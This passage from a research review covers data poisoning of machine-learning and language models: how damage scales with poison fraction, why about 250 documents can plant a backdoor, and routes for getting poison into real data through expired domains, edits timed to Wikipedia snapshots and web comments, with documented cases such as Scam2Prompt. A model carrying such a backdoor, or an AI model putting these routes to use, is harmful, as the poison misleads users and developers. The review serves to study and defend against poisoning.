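Their example is ridge regression on *heavy-tailed* data, where very large values are rare but not negligible. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one example in 100 is larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. A smaller q makes extreme examples more common.

The learner limits the influence of each example with a cap, τ. A high cap preserves the information in large clean examples but also lets each poisoned example do more harm, since the attacker's labels grow with the cap. The best cap balances these two effects, and its dependence on f breaks the smoothness.

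Each example in the model affects only one weight. The outcome depends on the number of examples per weight, and there are two cases.

When the number of examples per weight stays fixed, a weight has only a few clean examples. A single poisoned one can shift it by an amount proportional to τ, which adds a squared error proportional to τ². The share of weights that receive a poisoned example is proportional to f. Leaving out constant factors, the total damage is

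τ^(−q) + fτ²

where the first term is the information lost to the cap. The two terms are equal when τ = f^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is then f^(q/(q+2)).

When examples are plentiful, every weight receives many clean and many poisoned ones. The poison shifts each weight only by about fτ, and the damage is

(τ^(−(q−1)) + fτ)²

The best cap is now proportional to f^(−1/q), and the damage is f^(2−2/q).

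| q | Exponent with few examples per weight | Exponent with plentiful examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

For q = 2 and 1 percent poison, the damage is about 0.1 when there are few examples per weight and 0.01 when there are many, ignoring constants. As q grows and extreme examples become rarer, the exponent for many examples per weight approaches 2, the value for smooth models. Simulations by Halder and colleagues, with q between 1.5 and 4, matched the predicted exponents.

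This model is a linear learner, and it can produce exponents well below 2 without any curved relations. An exponent near 1 in a language model is therefore not evidence that nonlinearity makes the language model fragile.

The connection to language models is still a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model learns some directions in its weights much more slowly than others and hasn't finished learning them when training stops. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters suggest that these slow directions are common enough. But the argument depends on further assumptions, which the researchers have not established, about how the poison acts on these directions and how long training lasts. They also warn that the power law may not hold for very small fractions.

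### Similar poison, different outcomes

Souly and colleagues and Halder and colleagues both trained models on text in which a trigger leads to gibberish, but they used perplexity differently. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the text a model writes after the trigger, while Halder and colleagues used it to measure how well a model predicts text unrelated to the trigger. The same poisoned documents can succeed completely by one measure and have almost no effect by the other.

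Suppose that 1 percent poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text by 5 percent, and that the power law's exponent is 1. If the power law held that far down, the 0.00016 percent that 250 documents make up in the largest dataset would raise perplexity by 0.0008 percent. Users would not notice this change, but the backdoor would still work. Studies of backdoors also suggest that small amounts of poison have little effect on general performance. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 0.1 percent poison left the average score on standard tests within one point of the clean model's.

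By contrast, an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general has to add poison in proportion to the clean text to keep the damage constant. If the exponent were 1 and C stayed the same, the same 250 documents would do about 1/22 as much damage in the largest dataset as in the smallest.

The experimental evidence is stronger for a fixed number than for a percentage. Souly and colleagues tested the count directly by holding it fixed while changing the dataset size. Halder and colleagues varied the fraction, but the damage at a given fraction also changed with model size and training length. The case for a percentage therefore rests more on theory, in which the training loss depends on the mixture of clean and poisoned data and not on the total amount. A direct test of the percentage would be to train the same model on datasets of different sizes, each with the same fraction of poison,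 and compare the final rise in perplexity.

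## How much of a real dataset an attacker can control

In the experiments so far, researchers chose how much poison to add. A real attacker has to get every false record or document into the data, and how hard that is depends on who supplies the data and who checks it.

### One contributor among 59

On average, each of the 59 contributors to the warfarin dataset supplied the records of about 97 patients, or 1.7 percent of the total. Müller and colleagues point out that this is close to the 2 percent of poisoned data that harmed most of their models. They suggest several hypothetical attackers with a motive, including a malicious doctor, a company trying to damage a competitor and someone betting on a fall in a share price.

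Poisoning 20 percent of the records would take twelve average contributors out of the 59. If the dishonest contributors were added to 59 honest ones instead, it would take fifteen, because 15/(59 + 15) is 20.3 percent. Twelve contributors are unlikely to conspire, but contributions may vary widely in size, and someone who supplied ten times the average could poison 17 percent of the records alone.

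When anyone can contribute to a dataset, one attacker can pose as many contributors. Jagielski and colleagues mention VirusTotal, an online service that collects signs of malicious software and accepts submissions from attackers. They also describe medical models that learn from patients' devices, where an attacker who controls a few devices could send false measurements.

### Buying web addresses that a dataset still uses

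Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that this lets an attacker change a dataset after its release. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is part of the published list.

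The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and used prices from July 2023. In every dataset, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of the images for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, 0.01 percent is about 41,000 images, or nearly 700 per dollar. The share an attacker could control for $1,000 ranges from 0.02 to 0.79 percent across the datasets according to the paper's text, but from 0.01 to 0.61 percent according to its table.

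Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000.

Buying a domain doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. To find out how many new downloads an attacker could reach, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

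These figures show how much of a dataset an attacker could control and at what price, but only training a model can show whether 0.01 percent poison would harm it. The researchers therefore replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a neural network that matches images with text. The network gave the target picture the attacker's label in 60 percent of cases. Another attack, meant to make a filter for sexual content block a chosen picture, worked more than 90 percent of the time. Each attack targeted a single picture, so the results don't show how much poison it would take to lower the network's overall accuracy.

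The researchers contacted the maintainers, and by the paper's May 2024 revision, six datasets had added *cryptographic hashes*, short codes calculated from the original image files. A downloader can recalculate the code and reject any file that has changed. The researchers also added this check as an option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. Three newer datasets had come out without hashes by then.

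The check can also discard images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard all the others, though most had probably changed harmlessly. Publishing hashes also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but almost all the popular download tools ignored them.

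### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers usually train models on a saved copy of the encyclopedia. If a false edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

An attacker can predict roughly when each Wikipedia article will be copied. English Wikipedia starts a new copy on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. If it reached an article five hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about 30 minutes.

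They studied edits from January 2021 to June 2022 without making any of their own. Volunteers took more than an hour to undo about a third of the edits they reversed. After allowing for edits that would come too late and edits that volunteers would undo too soon, they estimated that at least 6.5 percent of malicious edits would end up in the copy. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to edit about 3,850. Wikipedia would probably block an account that made so many malicious edits, though an attacker could also retry edits or choose articles that few volunteers watch. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

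Carlini and colleagues recommended copying the articles in random order, or waiting a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing the copy. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying procedure.

### Comments on other people's websites

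An attacker can also add text to a page by posting a comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a language model. They took saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pre-training, and replaced real comments with their own. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

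Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. The inserted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9 percent of cases, and 5.5 percent of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. But most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. The real number would be higher because some sites require an account or block automated posts.

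Those 250 comments would also contain far less poison than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

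The researchers tested the effect of such claims by training language models on data that included text praising one company over a competitor. With 0.001 percent of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the praised company in 63.7 percent of test questions, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 11.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

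That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. If about 4 percent of posted comments survive, the attacker would have to post around 260,000 of them. The effect mostly disappears during later training.

### Documented cases

Evidence that attackers have poisoned real training data is much weaker than evidence that they could. None of the cases below has both a known amount of poison and a measured effect on a trained model.

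Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in the older dataset, whose new owner was a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. The search could have missed subtle changes, because it looked for images that differed noticeably from the originals.

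The best-known case involving a deployed system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) attributes the messages to users who deliberately provoked it, but doesn't estimate how many messages those users sent. A chatbot can repeat what a user has just written without having learned it, so Tay's messages alone don't prove that its training data were poisoned.

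In November 2024, a programmer asked ChatGPT for code to trade a cryptocurrency. The code sent his digital wallet's key to a fraudulent web address, and he lost about $2,500. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) report in *Scam2Prompt* that scammers had spread false instructions containing the address on several sites for programmers, including GitHub and Stack Exchange. Nobody has established how many pages they planted or whether they meant to influence model training as well as human readers.

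A chatbot with a search tool can find a planted page while answering, so the programmer's loss doesn't prove that the model learned the address in training. Chen and colleagues therefore tested four models without search tools. They wrote ordinary programming requests based on known scam pages, and 4.24 percent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They conclude that the training data included scam pages, which is likely, though a model could also invent a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. The rate for everyday programming is probably much lower, because all the requests covered the same subjects as scam sites.

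The researchers then gave seven models released in 2025 1,377 requests that had misled all four earlier models. The newer models produced malicious addresses in 12.9 to 47.3 percent of cases. The problem therefore persisted, but these rates come from requests chosen because they had worked before.

Opponents of AI companies have also tried to poison training data openly. Poison Fountain is a service that sends web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes is a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for the output of such tools. It found 564 different documents at three sites that users had disclosed on Reddit, 495 of them from Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain.

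The 14 are a minimum because other websites can pass Poison Fountain's output to crawlers, and researchers can't find copies by searching for known passages when the service generates new text for every request. The number of documents in an archive doesn't show how many reach a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents in part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl.

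Filters would not necessarily remove the errors. The researchers found faults in about two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code they checked, yet 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary GitHub code. Between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on the filters.

The researchers didn't train a model on this material, so its effect is unknown. The 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor aren't a useful guide here, because faulty code without a trigger has to compete with a lot of correct code.

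### 20 records, 20 million documents or 250 documents

Controlling 2 percent of the data can be easy in a small shared dataset but infeasible in one collected from the web. The table compares three budgets, assuming that 59 contributors supply equal shares of the patient records and that the billion documents come from the web.

| Budget | Poison count | Poison fraction | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
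| 2% of 1,000 patient records | 20 | 2% | Slightly more than one contributor |
| 2% of a billion documents | 20 million | 2% | More than any of the web methods above could supply |
| 250 of a billion documents | 250 | 0.000025% | About 6,300 comments or 3,850 Wikipedia edits |

To poison 2 percent of a billion documents, an attacker would need to control 20 million. Graf and colleagues estimate that poisoned comments on every suitable page would reach only about 0.13 percent of the documents, or 1.3 million. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, so at that share even an attacker who controlled every article would have only 670,000 of the billion. Expired domains wouldn't be enough either, if text datasets resemble the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined. In each of those with more than 3 million images, expired domains hosted less than 2 percent of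 the images, and an attacker couldn't have bought all of those domains.

An attacker who needs only 250 documents has a much easier task. The numbers of comments and edits in the table are rough minimums for what it might take to place those documents, and a particular model might need more documents, or longer ones.

In the patient data, the same number of false records, 250, added to 1,000 real ones would make up 20 percent of the training set.
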